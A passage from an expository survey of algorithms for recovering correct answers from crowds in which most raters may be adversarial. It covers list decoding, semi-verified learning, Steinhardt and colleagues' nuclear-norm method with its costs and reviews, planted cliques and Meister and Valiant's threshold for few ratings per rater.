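Charikar and colleagues show that each model can be turned into the other. To choose a single answer from a list, the manager needs verified points in proportion to the logarithm of the list's length.

Suppose α is 0.2 and the manager has a list of five candidates. One is exactly right, and each of the other four is wrong on at least 20% of the items. The manager rates 20 random items and crosses out every candidate that disagrees with any of these ratings. A wrong candidate agrees with any one trusted rating at most 80% of the time, and with all 20 at most 1.2% of the time (0.8^20). So at least 95% of the time, all four wrong candidates are crossed out and only the right answer remains. This calculation doesn't depend on the total number of items, so 20 trusted ratings are enough for a thousand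 items or a million.

The table shows how many random trusted ratings guarantee the same 95% for other lists, if one candidate is exactly right.

| Every wrong candidate is wrong on at least | 5 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of items | 20 | 35 | 76 |
| 5% of items | 86 | 148 | 328 |
| 1% of items | 437 | 756 | 1,673 |

A list 200,000 times as long needs less than four times as many trusted ratings. Telling apart candidates that are nearly the same takes many more ratings, but choosing the wrong one then does less harm.

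The manager should pick the 20 items after the raters have finished, or keep the choice secret. If colluders knew which items the manager would check, they could answer those correctly and lie about the rest.

The manager needs fewer trusted ratings if the candidates guide the choice of items to rate. The manager finds an item on which at least two surviving candidates disagree, rates it and crosses out every candidate that got it wrong. Each rating removes at least one candidate and never removes the right one, so four ratings are always enough to reduce five candidates to one. The manager needs all four if, for example, each wrong candidate makes its mistakes on a different fifth of the items.

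#### When the best candidate or the trusted ratings are imperfect

Crossing out a candidate after one disagreement with a trusted rating is too strict if no candidate is perfect. If the best candidate is wrong on 2% of the items, it disagrees with at least one of 20 random trusted ratings 33% of the time. The manager should count each candidate's disagreements and keep the one with the fewest. If the items are yes/no questions and the other four candidates are each wrong on at least 20%, 32 random trusted ratings are enough for a 95% chance of picking the best.

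Errors in the trusted ratings have a similar effect. If the trusted ratings are wrong 10% of the time, a perfect candidate passes 20 strict checks in a row only 12% of the time. Counting disagreements also fixes this and takes 37 trusted ratings.

The manager can also use trusted ratings only on items where candidates disagree. The candidates play four matches, and the winner of each match faces the next candidate. Each match uses up to five trusted ratings on random items where the two candidates differ, and the candidate that agrees with more of them wins, so the manager needs at most 20 trusted ratings. If the best candidate is wrong on 2% of all items, it is right on at least 10 out of 11 of the items where it differs from a bad candidate, so it wins all its matches at least 97% of the time. If the best candidate is perfect but 10% of the trusted ratings are wrong, it wins all its matches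 about 97% of the time.

These figures assume that errors in the trusted ratings are independent. If a trusted expert tends to make the same errors as one of the false camps, more ratings from that expert will favour that camp more strongly.

Trusted ratings can identify the best candidate on the list but can't improve it. According to *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025), the error in typical semi-verified results depends on α and doesn't shrink as the number of clean samples grows. Chen and colleagues reduce the error by choosing from a longer, more accurate list, which takes a number of trusted points proportional to log(L)/ε². Since log(L) is proportional to 1/ε², halving the error can take 16 times as many trusted points. Estimating a d-dimensional average from trusted points alone takes a number proportional to d/ε², so the list saves trusted data only when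 d is large compared with log²(1/α)/ε².

### Turning a semi-verified method into a list

Charikar and colleagues also convert in the other direction, starting with a method that needs k verified points. The manager draws k points at random from the untrusted data, runs the method as if they were verified, and records the result. All k points are good with probability about α^k, so the manager repeats this a number of times proportional to (1/α)^k. At least one result is then likely to come from only good points.

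With an α of 0.2 and a k of 3, one draw in 125 is entirely good, and 375 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one. With a k of 20, the number needed for the five candidates above, only one draw in about 95 trillion is entirely good. Converting a list of five into a semi-verified method and back therefore produces an impractically long list. The conversion back to a list is practical only for methods that need very few verified points.

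Crowds have an advantage here because reliability is a property of the rater. The manager can draw one rater and treat all of that rater's answers as trusted, which is correct with probability α instead of α^k. Fourteen raters drawn at random from a large crowd with an α of 0.2 include at least one reliable rater 95.6% of the time, and treating each of them in turn as trusted gives a list of 14 candidates. This works only if each rater has answered enough items to replace the manager's own ratings and the method can tolerate a reliable rater's ordinary mistakes.

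Some semi-verified methods don't need a list. Charikar and colleagues also show that untrusted data can narrow the search to a small region that contains a good answer but may contain infinitely many other answers. In some problems, a single verified point is then enough to find a fairly good answer in the region. The same three researchers' 2016 method for crowds also uses the manager's ratings without producing a list.

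### Using a list without trusted ratings

A list can be enough when somebody can choose from it without rating any items. Balcan and colleagues suggest this for users who will recognise the grouping they want, and for cases where another constraint rules out the wrong answers. For example, a teacher who receives five possible sets of grades may doubt any that rank last year's best student last.

In other cases, the manager wants the whole list. Balcan and colleagues mention exploring data to find every interesting way of grouping it. Diakonikolas and colleagues use list decoding on data from several populations. Any of the populations can be treated as the good one, so the list contains an estimate for each. A manager could also use the whole list if groups of raters differ in taste rather than honesty. For example, if some film reviewers love horror and others hate it, both groups' scores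 are useful.

If at least one candidate on the list is exactly right, any answer that all the candidates share is correct. How much this helps depends on the adversaries. If colluders answer honestly except about one product, the candidates agree on almost every item. If four false candidates are each wrong on a different fifth of the yes/no items, all the candidates agree only on the remaining fifth. If the list contains a reward model and its exact reverse, this method settles nothing, because the two disagree about every comparison.

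A list is much less useful when the manager needs one complete answer, for example to pay students' prizes or to train a single AI system. The earlier example of three camps showed that neither picking a candidate at random nor averaging them all is a safe way to get that answer.

Some problems have no short list. Cheraghchi and colleagues study data in which noise may corrupt some details of every example, so there may be no group of clean examples to find. One rule they consider is whether an odd number of certain yes/no details are "yes". For this rule, the length of any list sure to contain a nearly correct answer must grow exponentially with the number of details. The logarithm of that length is proportional to the number of details, so choosing from the list by the usual method would take about as many trusted examples as learning the rule without any untrusted data. The short lists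 for crowds depend on some raters being reliable on everything they rate, apart from independent errors. If every rater were honest about some items and dishonest about others, the 1/α count would not apply.

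## Finding the best items when each rater sees only a few

A manager can use a few trusted ratings to pick the right answer from a short list, but the list is hard to make in a real crowd. Most pairs of raters share no item, so the manager can't sort raters into camps by comparing pairs. The 2016 paper by Steinhardt and colleagues gives a method that avoids this problem when the task is to find the best items. The method works out a list of favourites for every rater from the whole rating matrix at once, then uses the manager's own ratings to decide whose favourites to use. It works for any fraction α above zero of reliable raters, even if all the others are adversarial. The proof requires far more ratings than any real project could collect, mostly to allow for the adversaries.

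### The goal and the assumptions about reliable raters

There are n raters and m items, with at least as many items as raters. Each item has a true quality between 0 and 1, which is the score the manager would give it on average. The manager wants the best fraction β of the items, which is the top 1,000 if there are 10,000 items and β is 0.1. In that case, the method returns at most 1,000 items whose average quality is close to that of the true top 1,000. The two sets may differ, since swapping one item for another that is almost as good does little harm.

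Only the order of a rater's scores matters for finding the best items, so harsh and lenient raters can both be reliable. A manager who also wants scores can find the top 10%, the next 10% and so on, then rate a few items from each group.

One of the proof's two assumptions about reliable raters is that their errors are independent. A reliable rater's score for an item is that rater's average view of the item plus an error that doesn't depend on any other score. Reliable raters who copy each other break this assumption, but a misconception they all share doesn't, because it changes their average views and leaves their errors independent. Unreliable raters may look at every earlier score before they answer, but they can't react to the manager's ratings because the manager rates last.

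The other assumption limits such misconceptions. Let r(j) be the true quality of item j, and let A(j) be the average score a particular reliable rater would give it. The raters are (L, ε₀)-monotonic if, for every reliable rater and every pair of items where j is at least as good as j′,

r(j) − r(j′) ≤ L × (A(j) − A(j′)) + ε₀.

The number L measures how much raters may shrink the differences between items, and ε₀ is the largest difference in quality that they may miss altogether. A rater who takes 0.2 off every score has an L of 1, and a rater who gives half the deserved score has an L of 2. A rater who gives full marks to everything above 0.8 can't tell an item of quality 0.8 from a perfect one, so ε₀ must be 0.2.

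Steinhardt and colleagues give the example of items that are either good (1) or bad (0) and raters who are right 60% of the time. These raters give good items an average of 0.6 and bad items an average of 0.4. The averages differ by 0.2 while the true values differ by 1, so L is 5 and ε₀ is 0. For raters who are right 90% of the time, L is 1.25.

They call the condition mild and doubt that raters who violate it should be called reliable. But the condition defines reliability by the manager's judgment, so an honest film reviewer who loves horror counts as unreliable if the manager hates it.

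### The theorem

Let k be the number of items each rater scores and k₀ the number the manager scores. In the simplest case, the average scores of reliable raters equal the true quality, and there are as many items as raters. The theorem then guarantees, with a probability of at least 99%, a set whose average quality is at most ε below the best possible, provided that

k ≥ C / (βα³ε⁴) and k₀ ≥ C′ × log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²),

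where C and C′ are constants that the paper does not work out. Neither formula contains the number of raters or items.

The general theorem covers (L, ε₀)-monotonic raters and any number of items m ≥ n. It has three changes:

1. The final error is (L + 1)ε + ε₀.
2. Each rater must score m/n times as many items, because somebody has to cover the extra items. The formula for k therefore gives the number of ratings per item.
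3. The manager can choose the probability of failure, δ. The ratings per rater grow in proportion to log³(1/δ), while the manager's own ratings grow only in proportion to a single logarithm.

The guarantee is much weaker when L is 5, as it is for raters who are right three times in five. If ε is 0.1, the set they return may be 0.6 worse than the best set, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raters who match the manager on average have an L of 1, and their set may be 0.2 worse. To get 0.2 from the less reliable raters, the manager must make ε three times smaller, which takes 81 times as many ratings from each of them.

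### The method

The manager first assigns each item to each rater with probability k/m, so each rater gets about k items. If a rater has more than 2k items or an item has more than 2k raters, the manager removes the extra assignments. The manager then enters the ratings in the matrix and fills every empty cell with a zero, so a missing rating counts the same as the worst possible rating. This does little harm because random assignment gives every item about the same number of raters, so the good items still get higher totals.

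#### A list of favourites for every rater

The next step is to solve an optimisation problem for a table M, which has the same shape as the rating matrix and contains numbers between 0 and 1. A 1 means that the item is on that rater's list of favourites, and a fraction means that it is partly on the list. The goal is to maximise the sum of the visible ratings, each multiplied by its matching entry in M, subject to two constraints.

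The row-sum limit caps each row's total at βm, so no rater's list can be longer than the number of items the manager wants. Without a further limit, each list would contain the items that rater scored highest, and would not use the other raters' scores.

The other limit is on the nuclear norm of M, which roughly measures how many different lists the table contains and how large they are. If a group of raters all have the same list, their part of the table has a nuclear norm of √(number of raters × number of items on the list). If their lists are completely different, the norm is much larger. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which are the strengths of the separate patterns that add up to the table. Standard methods can solve the problem with a limit on the nuclear norm, but limiting the number of patterns directly would make it very hard to compute.

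The two reliable raters from the first table in the introduction show how the limit combines scores from raters who have no item in common. Rater 1 scored A, C and F at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and rater 2 scored B, D and E at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. If each rater's list holds the three items that rater scored, the lists collect all 3.2 points with a nuclear norm of 3.46 (2√3), but they include the three worst items. If both raters have the list A, B, C, they collect 2.5 points with a nuclear norm of 2.45 (√6). The shared list collects more points per unit of nuclear norm, so a tight limit favours it, and A, B and C are the three best items.

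The limit on the nuclear norm is (2/(αε)) × √(αβnm), where the square root is the nuclear norm that the reliable raters need for one shared list. With 100,000 raters, 100,000 items, an α of 0.2 and a β and ε of 0.1, the square root is about 14,000 and the limit is about 1.4 million. There can be at most five camps as large as the reliable group, and together they need at most about 71,000, which is well within the limit. Giving each of the 100,000 raters an unrelated list would need about 8 million, which the limit rules out.

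#### Choosing with the manager's ratings

The manager now rates about k₀ random items. The method scores each rater's row by summing the manager's ratings for the items on that rater's list, then averages the αn rows with the highest scores.

Suppose the manager wants the best three of the six items in the earlier example of three camps with permuted answer keys. Camp 1 lists A, B and C, Camp 2 lists C, D and E, and Camp 3 lists B, D and E. If the manager rates A at 1.0 and D at 0.4, Camp 1 scores 1.0 and the others score 0.4, so the reliable camp wins. If the manager had rated B at 0.8 and E at 0.2 instead, Camp 3 would have won with 1.0 against 0.8 for Camp 1. The manager has to rate enough items to make it unlikely that an unreliable camp wins.

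The rows of M work as an implicit list of candidates, as in list decoding, although the method never groups the raters. There are as many candidates as raters, and choosing the best of n candidates would normally require a number of trusted ratings proportional to log(n). Here the number depends on log(1/α) instead. A few rows out of a million may look good by luck, but the method uses the best αn rows, so luck would have to make all of those look good at once to mislead it.

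The chosen rows don't have to belong to reliable raters. Including an adversary's row does no harm if it contains the right items. The method therefore doesn't identify which raters are reliable, so a manager who wants to know whom to pay or ban would need another way to find out.

#### Turning the average into a set

Averaging the chosen rows gives each item a fraction, such as 0.4 for an item on 40% of the lists. The method uses randomized rounding to turn these fractions into a definite set. It lays the items end to end along a line, each with a length equal to its fraction, picks a random starting point between 0 and 1, and takes the item at that point and at every step of length 1 after it.

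For example, suppose the averages for items A to F are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, which add up to 3. Item A covers the part of the line from 0 to 0.9, B from 0.9 to 1.7, C from 1.7 to 2.2, D from 2.2 to 2.6, and E and F the rest. A starting point of 0.3 selects the items at 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3, which are A, B and D. A starting point of 0.1 selects A, B and C. Each item is selected with probability equal to its average, and the set never has more than three items.

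An unlucky draw can be worse than the average it came from, so the method checks each draw against a separate sample of the manager's ratings and tries again if the draw falls too far short. With β and ε both set to 0.1, about 1,800 attempts are enough in 99% of cases. Every attempt uses the same ratings, so retrying takes only extra computing time.

### Two attacks that explain the limits

In an appendix, Steinhardt and colleagues describe attacks that would succeed if the limits were different.

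The nuclear-norm limit has to be large enough for every camp. Suppose α and β are both 0.2, with the raters forming five camps and the items forming five blocks. Each camp gives a score of 1 to its own block and 0.9 to everything else. Only one camp is reliable, but nothing in the ratings distinguishes it from the others. If the limit allowed only one shared list, the program would have to drop camps before the manager had checked any of them, possibly including the reliable one. The limit therefore has to be at least 1/α times what the reliable camp needs by itself.

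The row-sum limit stops raters from gaining influence by approving too many items. Suppose the manager asked for all items with quality above one half, without limiting list length. The program would then count each rating as its distance above or below one half. The paper's illustration has ten raters and twelve items, two of them good. Four reliable raters approve the two good items, and three pairs of adversaries each approve a random six items.

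| Group | Points collected | Nuclear norm needed | Points per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four reliable raters, two items | 4 | 2.83 | 1.41 |
| A pair of adversaries, six items | 6 | 3.46 | 1.73 |
| The same pair, if limited to two items | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

Without the row-sum limit, each pair of adversaries adds more to the objective per unit of nuclear norm than the four reliable raters do, so the program uses its nuclear-norm limit on the adversaries' lists first. Fitting all of them would require a limit about 1/β times as large. With the row-sum limit, adversaries gain no advantage by rating more items highly.

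### Why the method works

The proof first shows that random noise does little harm, and then that the adversaries can't do much harm through the nuclear-norm limit.

For the noise, imagine a corrected version of the rating matrix in which every reliable rater's row contains that rater's average views, scaled down to allow for the empty cells. The adversaries' rows stay as they are, since the proof assumes nothing about them. The difference between the real matrix and the corrected one is noise. For any permitted table M, the noise can change the sum that the program maximises by at most

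(strength of the strongest pattern in the noise) × (nuclear norm of M).

A theorem about random matrices bounds the strength of the strongest pattern by a constant times √k, and the program limits the nuclear norm. Reliable raters give the best items at most about αβkn points, and the proof requires the product of these two bounds to be at most ½ε of that amount. Solving for k gives the theorem's formula, k ≥ C/(βα³ε⁴) when m = n.

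The calculation also shows why the formula gives such a large k. If the nuclear-norm limit only had to allow for the reliable raters' list, k would have to be about 1/(αβε²), which is 5,000 in the running example. Allowing for 1/α camps multiplies this by 1/α², to 125,000. The limit also contains a factor of 2/ε, which, ignoring constants, multiplies k by 1/ε², to 12.5 million. Steinhardt and colleagues say they needed the 2/ε factor to control the adversaries but don't know whether it can be avoided.

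The other part of the proof is the paper's main technical contribution. Earlier methods for clustering networks mostly avoided the problem. Some required adversaries to be less accurate than reliable raters on every item, which rules out most strategic lying, and one robust method allowed adversaries to change only a vanishing share of the data.

Without the nuclear-norm limit, the program would choose each row separately, and no rater could affect anyone else's list. The limit applies to all rows together, so the program may shrink a reliable rater's list to make room for an adversary's. This effect is small if raising the limit by one unit would barely improve the program's objective, but if the improvement would be large, adversaries with attractive lists can shrink reliable raters' lists a lot.

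Because the budget is generous, the penalty per unit used is low. Steinhardt and colleagues show that at a penalty of εk√(αβn/m) per unit, a table that exceeded the budget would lose more points than it could collect. An empty table would be better, so the actual penalty can't be higher. They then show that the pressure the budget puts on the reliable rows has the same form for each row and is at most proportional to the penalty. The total damage is at most a fraction √2 × ε of the αβkn points.

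Adding the noise gives an average error of (1 + √2)ε for the reliable raters' lists, measured by their own average scores. Rescaling ε removes the constant. By monotonicity, this becomes an error of Lε + ε₀ when measured by the manager's scores. Choosing among rows adds another ε, which gives the theorem's (L + 1)ε + ε₀.

### What it costs

The table gives the values of the formulas for equal numbers of raters and items, with natural logarithms and all constants set to 1. The last column is log(1/α)/(min(α, β) × ε²), a rate that Steinhardt and colleagues found it "tempting to hope" for but did not prove. They based it on a loose analogy with results about finding groups in networks.

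| α | β | ε | Ratings per rater | Ratings by the manager | Hoped-for ratings per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12,500,000 | 6,200 | 1,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000,000 | 6,900 | 2,300 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1,600,000 | 5,500 | 920 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 780,000 | 1,400 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 160,000 | 200 | 200 |

A person making one rating a minute for eight hours every day would need 71 years for the first row, or between three and four days under the hoped-for rate. The real constants could make these figures even larger. Allowing for a 1% chance of failure contributes a factor of log³(100), or about 98, if C is otherwise 1.

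The number of ratings each rater must give doesn't depend on n, but that means little at this scale. With equal numbers of raters and items, each rater must rate 12.5 million different items, so a project needs at least that many of each before the theorem applies. Having more items than raters doesn't help, because the ratings per rater rise in the same proportion and the crowd still needs 12.5 million people, about 75 times the number of MTurk workers that CloudResearch had vetted. Above this size, under the theorem, a project can grow a hundredfold without giving anyone more work.

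The nuclear-norm limit, the method's main tool, also has no effect when the crowd is too small. With an α of 0.2 and an ε of 0.1, the limit is so loose that it excludes no table when there are fewer than 2,000 raters, so the program would give each rater a separate list. A manager with a small crowd would have to use a tighter limit than the one in the proof, which would come with no guarantee. If everybody can rate everything, the manager could compare raters directly instead.

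The theorem shows how many ratings are enough, but far fewer may be needed. Steinhardt and colleagues say that k is probably not optimal. They also leave open whether each rater could do much less work when there are many more raters than items, and whether choosing questions based on earlier answers would help.

The manager's share of the work is much closer to practical. The manager needs 6,200 ratings regardless of the project's size, which is 0.05% of 12.5 million items. With only 5,000 items, the manager might as well rate all of them. The 6,200 ratings are also far more than the 20 trusted ratings that were enough to choose among five candidates in the previous section. That example assumed that one candidate was perfect and that each of the others was wrong on a fifth of all items. Here the candidates may differ only within the top tenth of the items, so nine out of ten of the manager's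 random ratings fall on items outside a given list.

In some cases, no method can reduce the manager's work by much. For α ≤ β, Steinhardt and colleagues give a lower bound proportional to 1/(βε²), which comes from the number of tosses needed to tell slightly different coins apart. When α, β and ε are all 0.1, this gives 1,000 ratings, compared with 6,900 from the theorem. Ignoring constants, the two differ only by a logarithmic factor. In the table, the lower bound applies only to this row and the last one, because α is larger than β in the others.

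### The reviewers' criticisms

NIPS (now NeurIPS) published six anonymous reviews of the paper by Steinhardt and colleagues. Most were favourable, and several reviewers praised the paper for assuming so little about bad raters, but reviewers also raised objections that still matter to anyone who wants to use the method.

One reviewer called the number of ratings needed from each rater "impractical even if all constants are 1/2", and another disliked the dependence on 1/ε⁴. The table above supports both objections. Two reviewers asked for a test on real data. The paper contains no experiments, so it doesn't show how the method performs with 30 or 300 ratings per rater.

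Two reviewers also questioned whether independence from n was surprising, because the number of reliable raters grows with n and the theorem permits a fixed error and a fixed chance of failure. If the chance of failure has to shrink as the project grows, the ratings per rater must increase, but only slowly. A failure probability of 1/n adds a factor proportional to log³(n).

The method requires the manager to rate some items, so several reviewers objected to the claim that it needs no gold questions. The manager's ratings supply the same kind of information as gold questions, but the method uses them differently. Gold questions test only raters who have answered them. If the manager rates 100 of 10,000 items and each rater scores 30, a rater shares only 0.3 items with the manager on average, which is too few to test anyone. The method can still score that rater's row because M fills in ratings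 for the items the rater didn't score.

The most confident reviewer complained that the manager must know α and ε. This is a minor problem for ε, because the manager chooses it as a target. Underestimating α is safe, as it was for list decoding, but halving the estimate multiplies the number of ratings each rater must give by eight.

The same reviewer struggled to think of an application, arguing that ratings on Amazon and Yelp are matters of taste, that ordinary labeling crowds contain spammers but few real adversaries, and that a teacher can deter students from cheating by marking some of the work and punishing offenders. The point about spammers is strong, since cheaper methods based on agreement can often deal with them. The theorem's method is worth the extra cost only if the bad raters coordinate or agree with one another for some other reason.

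### Planted partitions with adversarial members

Charikar and colleagues describe the 2016 paper as an early version of their work on untrusted data. Their later method applies to the planted partition model, a related problem in which a network contains hidden groups.

For example, n students in a class might mark each other's work. An arrow from one student to another means that the first has read and approved the second's work. Members of a hidden group approve each other's work with probability a/n and anybody else's with the lower probability b/n. Some students belong to no group and may approve whatever they like. Let α be the smallest group's share of the class.

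The method returns a number of sets proportional to 1/α, and every hidden group closely matches at least one of them. The share of the class that such a set misplaces is at most a constant times

a × log(2/α) / (α² × (a − b)²).

This has to be smaller than α, because otherwise the set could miss a whole group. The condition is that (a − b)²/a is much larger than log(2/α)/α³, which is 288 when α is 0.2. If b is half of a, then a must be well above 1,150, again ignoring constants, so a student in a group makes more than 575 approvals. Efficient methods for networks without corrupted members need (a − b)²/a to be only about 1/α², which is 25 in this example.

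Tolerating an adversarial majority therefore adds a factor of roughly 1/α, plus a logarithm. In the later result, the number of responses needed also grows much more slowly as the required accuracy rises. Halving the share of misplaced students takes twice as many approvals, whereas halving ε in the 2016 theorem takes sixteen times as many ratings. This comparison is only approximate, because one error counts misplaced people and the other compares the quality of items.

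In *Resilience*, Steinhardt and colleagues proved a stronger bound for a similar network with one good group and arbitrary connections among everyone else. They describe the 1/α³ bound as weaker but computationally efficient, so achieving the stronger bound takes more computing time.

### Later work on networks with few corrupted members

Research on finding groups in networks has advanced a great deal since 2016, but most of the robust methods assume that few members are corrupted. Liu and Moitra (2022), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Community Detection*, allow an adversary to rewrite all the connections of a small share of the members. Their method's error is close to the best possible without an adversary, plus an amount proportional to the corrupted share. When 80% of the members are corrupted, such a bound doesn't rule out getting every member wrong.

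According to *Rate-optimal community detection near the KS threshold via node-robust algorithms* (2025), their method also needs a signal at least proportional to the 102nd power of the number of groups, which is a 72-digit number when there are five groups. The paper leaves open whether the square would be enough.

Other research has concentrated on sparse networks, where each member has only a few connections. *Reaching Kesten-Stigum Threshold in the Stochastic Block Model under Node Corruptions* (Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a small constant share of the members is corrupted, an efficient method can still do better than guessing with as few connections as a clean network would require. *Optimal Robust Community Detection* (Hopkins, Hua and colleagues, 2026) goes further for networks with two groups, giving a method that comes as close as desired to the best accuracy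 anyone could achieve without an adversary. The adversary can add or remove a small number of connections in proportion to the size of the network, and the permitted proportion depends on the accuracy required. Accuracy is measured without regard to which group has which name, so the method has the same up-to-a-sign ambiguity as the agreement-based methods described earlier.

None of these results applies to a crowd in which most raters are adversaries. But they suggest that sparse data alone are not an obstacle, because methods can combine many short chains of connections even when each member has only a few connections.

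### Planted cliques and very small reliable minorities

Researchers have studied adversarial majorities most thoroughly in the hidden clique problem, where a clique is a group whose members are all connected to each other. In the semi-random version, a network of n members contains a hidden clique of size s. Each clique member is connected to each outsider with probability one half, and an adversary chooses the connections among outsiders after seeing all the others.

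The clique corresponds to reliable raters who always agree. As with camps, a method can at best return a list that includes the hidden clique, with about n/s entries. Buhai, Kothari and Steurer (2022), in *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique*, point out that one randomly chosen member of the true clique is enough to identify it, because the cliques on the list hardly overlap. That member corresponds to a reliable rater the manager already knows.

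*Does robustness imply tractability?* (Steinhardt, 2017) proves that the clique must have at least about √n members to be found, however much computing time the method has. In a network of a million, that is 1,000 members, or α = 0.001. If the whole network were random apart from the clique, about 40 members would be enough in principle, although known efficient methods would still need around √n.

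Efficient methods have gradually approached this limit. The method of Charikar and colleagues needed a clique of about n^(2/3) × (log n)^(1/3), which is 24,000 in a network of a million if all constants are 1. Buhai and colleagues reduced this to n^(1/2 + c) for any c above zero, but the running time grows very quickly as c shrinks. *Semirandom Planted Clique and the Restricted Isometry Property* (Błasiok, Buhai and colleagues, 2024) gave a simple, fast method for cliques of √n × (log n)², or 191,000 in a network of a million. With equal constants, it would work for smaller cliques than the method of Charikar and colleagues only in networks of more than about 10^15 members. *Semirandom Planted Clique via 1-norm Isometry Property* (Guruswami and Wang, 2025) then proved that the same method works for cliques of √(n log n), or about 3,700 in a network of a million.

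The method writes each member's connections as a row of +1s and −1s, multiplies two rows entry by entry, and adds up the results. In a network of 10,000 with a clique of 2,000, two clique members get a total of about 2,000, give or take 90, because they agree on every clique member and at random about everybody else. A clique member and an ordinary outsider get about 0, give or take 100. The method picks a member at random and collects everyone whose total with that member exceeds 1,000. The pick is a clique member one time in five, and the collected group is then approximately the clique.

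An adversary can defeat the simple version by designing outsiders whose rows resemble those of many clique members, so its proof requires a clique of about n^(3/4). Błasiok and colleagues instead pick three members at random and multiply their rows entry by entry into one combined row. If all three are in the clique, the combined row is still +1 across the whole clique, and the adversary has to imitate far more combinations at once. When α is 0.2, only one triple in 125 consists entirely of clique members, so the method has to try more triples, but each attempt takes little computation.

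This shows that α can be very small when the data are complete and reliable members agree perfectly. In the network of 10,000, each member's row has 10,000 informative entries. The method compares whole rows, so it cannot work for a rater who has scored 30 of 10,000 items and shares none of them with most of the crowd.

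## How few ratings per rater are enough

The 2016 theorem and the clique methods both need many ratings from each rater. But with yes/no questions and a large enough crowd, three or four answers per rater can be enough, even if most raters are adversaries. Meister and Valiant (2017) worked out the exact minimum in *A Data Prism*.

In their setting there are n yes/no items, and each rater judges r of them, chosen at random. A fraction α of the raters is reliable, and each answer from a reliable rater is wrong with probability at most p, independently of the others. The remaining raters may answer in any way. As in the semi-verified model of Charikar and colleagues, the manager also has trusted ratings for a few random items. Meister and Valiant prove that the manager can recover the right answers to nearly all the items if there are enough raters and

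α > 1/(2 − 2p)^r.

The number of trusted ratings depends on r and on the required accuracy, but not on n.

### Where the threshold comes from

Raters who judged the same r items can each give one of 2^r patterns of answers. For two items, the patterns are yes/yes, yes/no, no/yes and no/no. A reliable rater gets all r answers right with probability (1 − p)^r, so the fully correct pattern has a share of at least α(1 − p)^r, whatever the other raters do. The condition on α is equivalent to requiring this minimum share to be more than 1/2^r.

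The shares of the 2^r patterns add up to 1, so they can't all be above 1/2^r. If the manager crosses out every pattern with a share of 1/2^r or less, this eliminates at least one pattern and always keeps the correct one.

Suppose α is 0.3, reliable raters make no mistakes, and 1,000 raters have judged items A and B. The right answer to both is yes.

| Answers to A and B | Reliable raters | Other raters | Total |
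|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| Yes, no | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| No, yes | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| No, no | 0 | 360 | 360 |

A majority vote gets A wrong, by 660 to 340. Three of the four answer patterns for A and B have more than 250 raters, so the manager crosses out only "yes, no". The manager learns very little about A and B from this, but every other pair of items provides a similar small fact, and together these facts almost determine the answers.

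#### Below the threshold

If α is exactly 0.25 in the same example, 250 reliable raters answer "yes, yes", and the other 750 can split equally among the three wrong patterns. Every pattern then has 250 raters, just as if the whole crowd had tossed coins. The adversaries can do this for every pair, so the ratings contain no information, however many raters there are. Trusted ratings help only on the items they cover.

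The same attack works for any r and p when α is at or below the threshold. Reliable raters give the correct pattern more often than any other, and their correct patterns make up at most 1/2^r of all answers. The adversaries can therefore bring every pattern's share up to exactly 1/2^r, so Meister and Valiant's threshold is the best possible.

The attack needs adversaries who know the right answers, but little coordination. When p is 0 and α is at the threshold, each adversary only has to pick one of the wrong patterns at random. When r is 10, such an adversary answers any single item correctly 49.95% of the time and looks like someone guessing at random.

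#### How the threshold depends on r and p

| Chance that a reliable rater's answer is wrong | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 1/1,024 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 17% | about 1/357 |
| 0.3 | 51% | 36% | about 1/29 |

Each entry is the share of reliable raters that the crowd must exceed. Ordinary mistakes raise this threshold a lot, because the argument depends on reliable raters getting the whole pattern right. A reliable rater gets ten answers all correct 35% of the time if p is 0.1, but only 3% of the time if p is 0.3. When α is 0.2, three items per rater are enough if p is 0 or 0.1, but five are needed if p is 0.3 and nine if p is 0.4.

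If each rater gives only one answer, the threshold is at least one half, so reliable raters must be the majority. Methods can tolerate an unreliable majority only by using records of which answers came from the same person. A company that stores ratings without recording who gave them therefore needs a reliable majority, even if each rater judged many items.

### The ratings as a constraint satisfaction problem

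In a constraint satisfaction problem, such as Sudoku, the solver assigns values to variables while following rules about which combinations are allowed. In Meister and Valiant's version, each item is a variable that can be yes or no, and each set of r items has a list of allowed patterns, the ones the manager hasn't crossed out. The true answers satisfy every constraint, and researchers call them a planted assignment because they are fixed in advance and hidden in the puzzle.

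The method doesn't use the ratings again after this step. It works on any puzzle of this kind in which every set of r items has at least one forbidden pattern and the true answers break no rule. Adversaries can influence only which wrong patterns remain.

### The algorithm for pairs

A forbidden pattern for a pair of items gives two implications. If "A yes, B no" is forbidden, then a yes for A implies a yes for B, and a no for B implies a no for A.

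Suppose there are five items, A to E, whose true answers are yes, yes, no, yes and no. For each pair of items, the adversaries have kept all but one pattern of answers possible. The table shows the pattern that is ruled out, with the answer for the item on the left first.

| | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes, no | yes, yes | no, yes | yes, yes |
| B | | no, no | no, yes | no, no |
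| C | | | yes, no | yes, yes |
| D | | | | yes, yes |

The next table rewrites these ten rules as implications.

| Item | If it is yes | If it is no | Optimistic value | Pessimistic value | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B yes, C no, E no | D no | yes | no | yes |
| B | nothing | A no, C yes, D no, E yes | no | yes | yes |
| C | A no, D yes, E no | B yes | yes | no | no |
| D | A yes, B yes, E no | C no | yes | no | yes |
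| E | A no, C no, D no | B yes | yes | no | no |

Meister and Valiant call whichever of an item's two values would settle more of the other items optimistic, because the manager would make fast progress if it were true. They call the other value pessimistic. Each other item is settled by at least one of the two values, so the optimistic value settles at least half of them.

The algorithm then works in rounds:

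1. Find the optimistic and pessimistic value of every unsettled item.
2. Guess that all of them have their pessimistic values.
3. Compare this guess with trusted ratings for a random sample of the items.
4. If the whole sample matches, accept the guess for every item.
5. If an item in the sample doesn't match, it has its optimistic value. Settle that item and all the items it implies.
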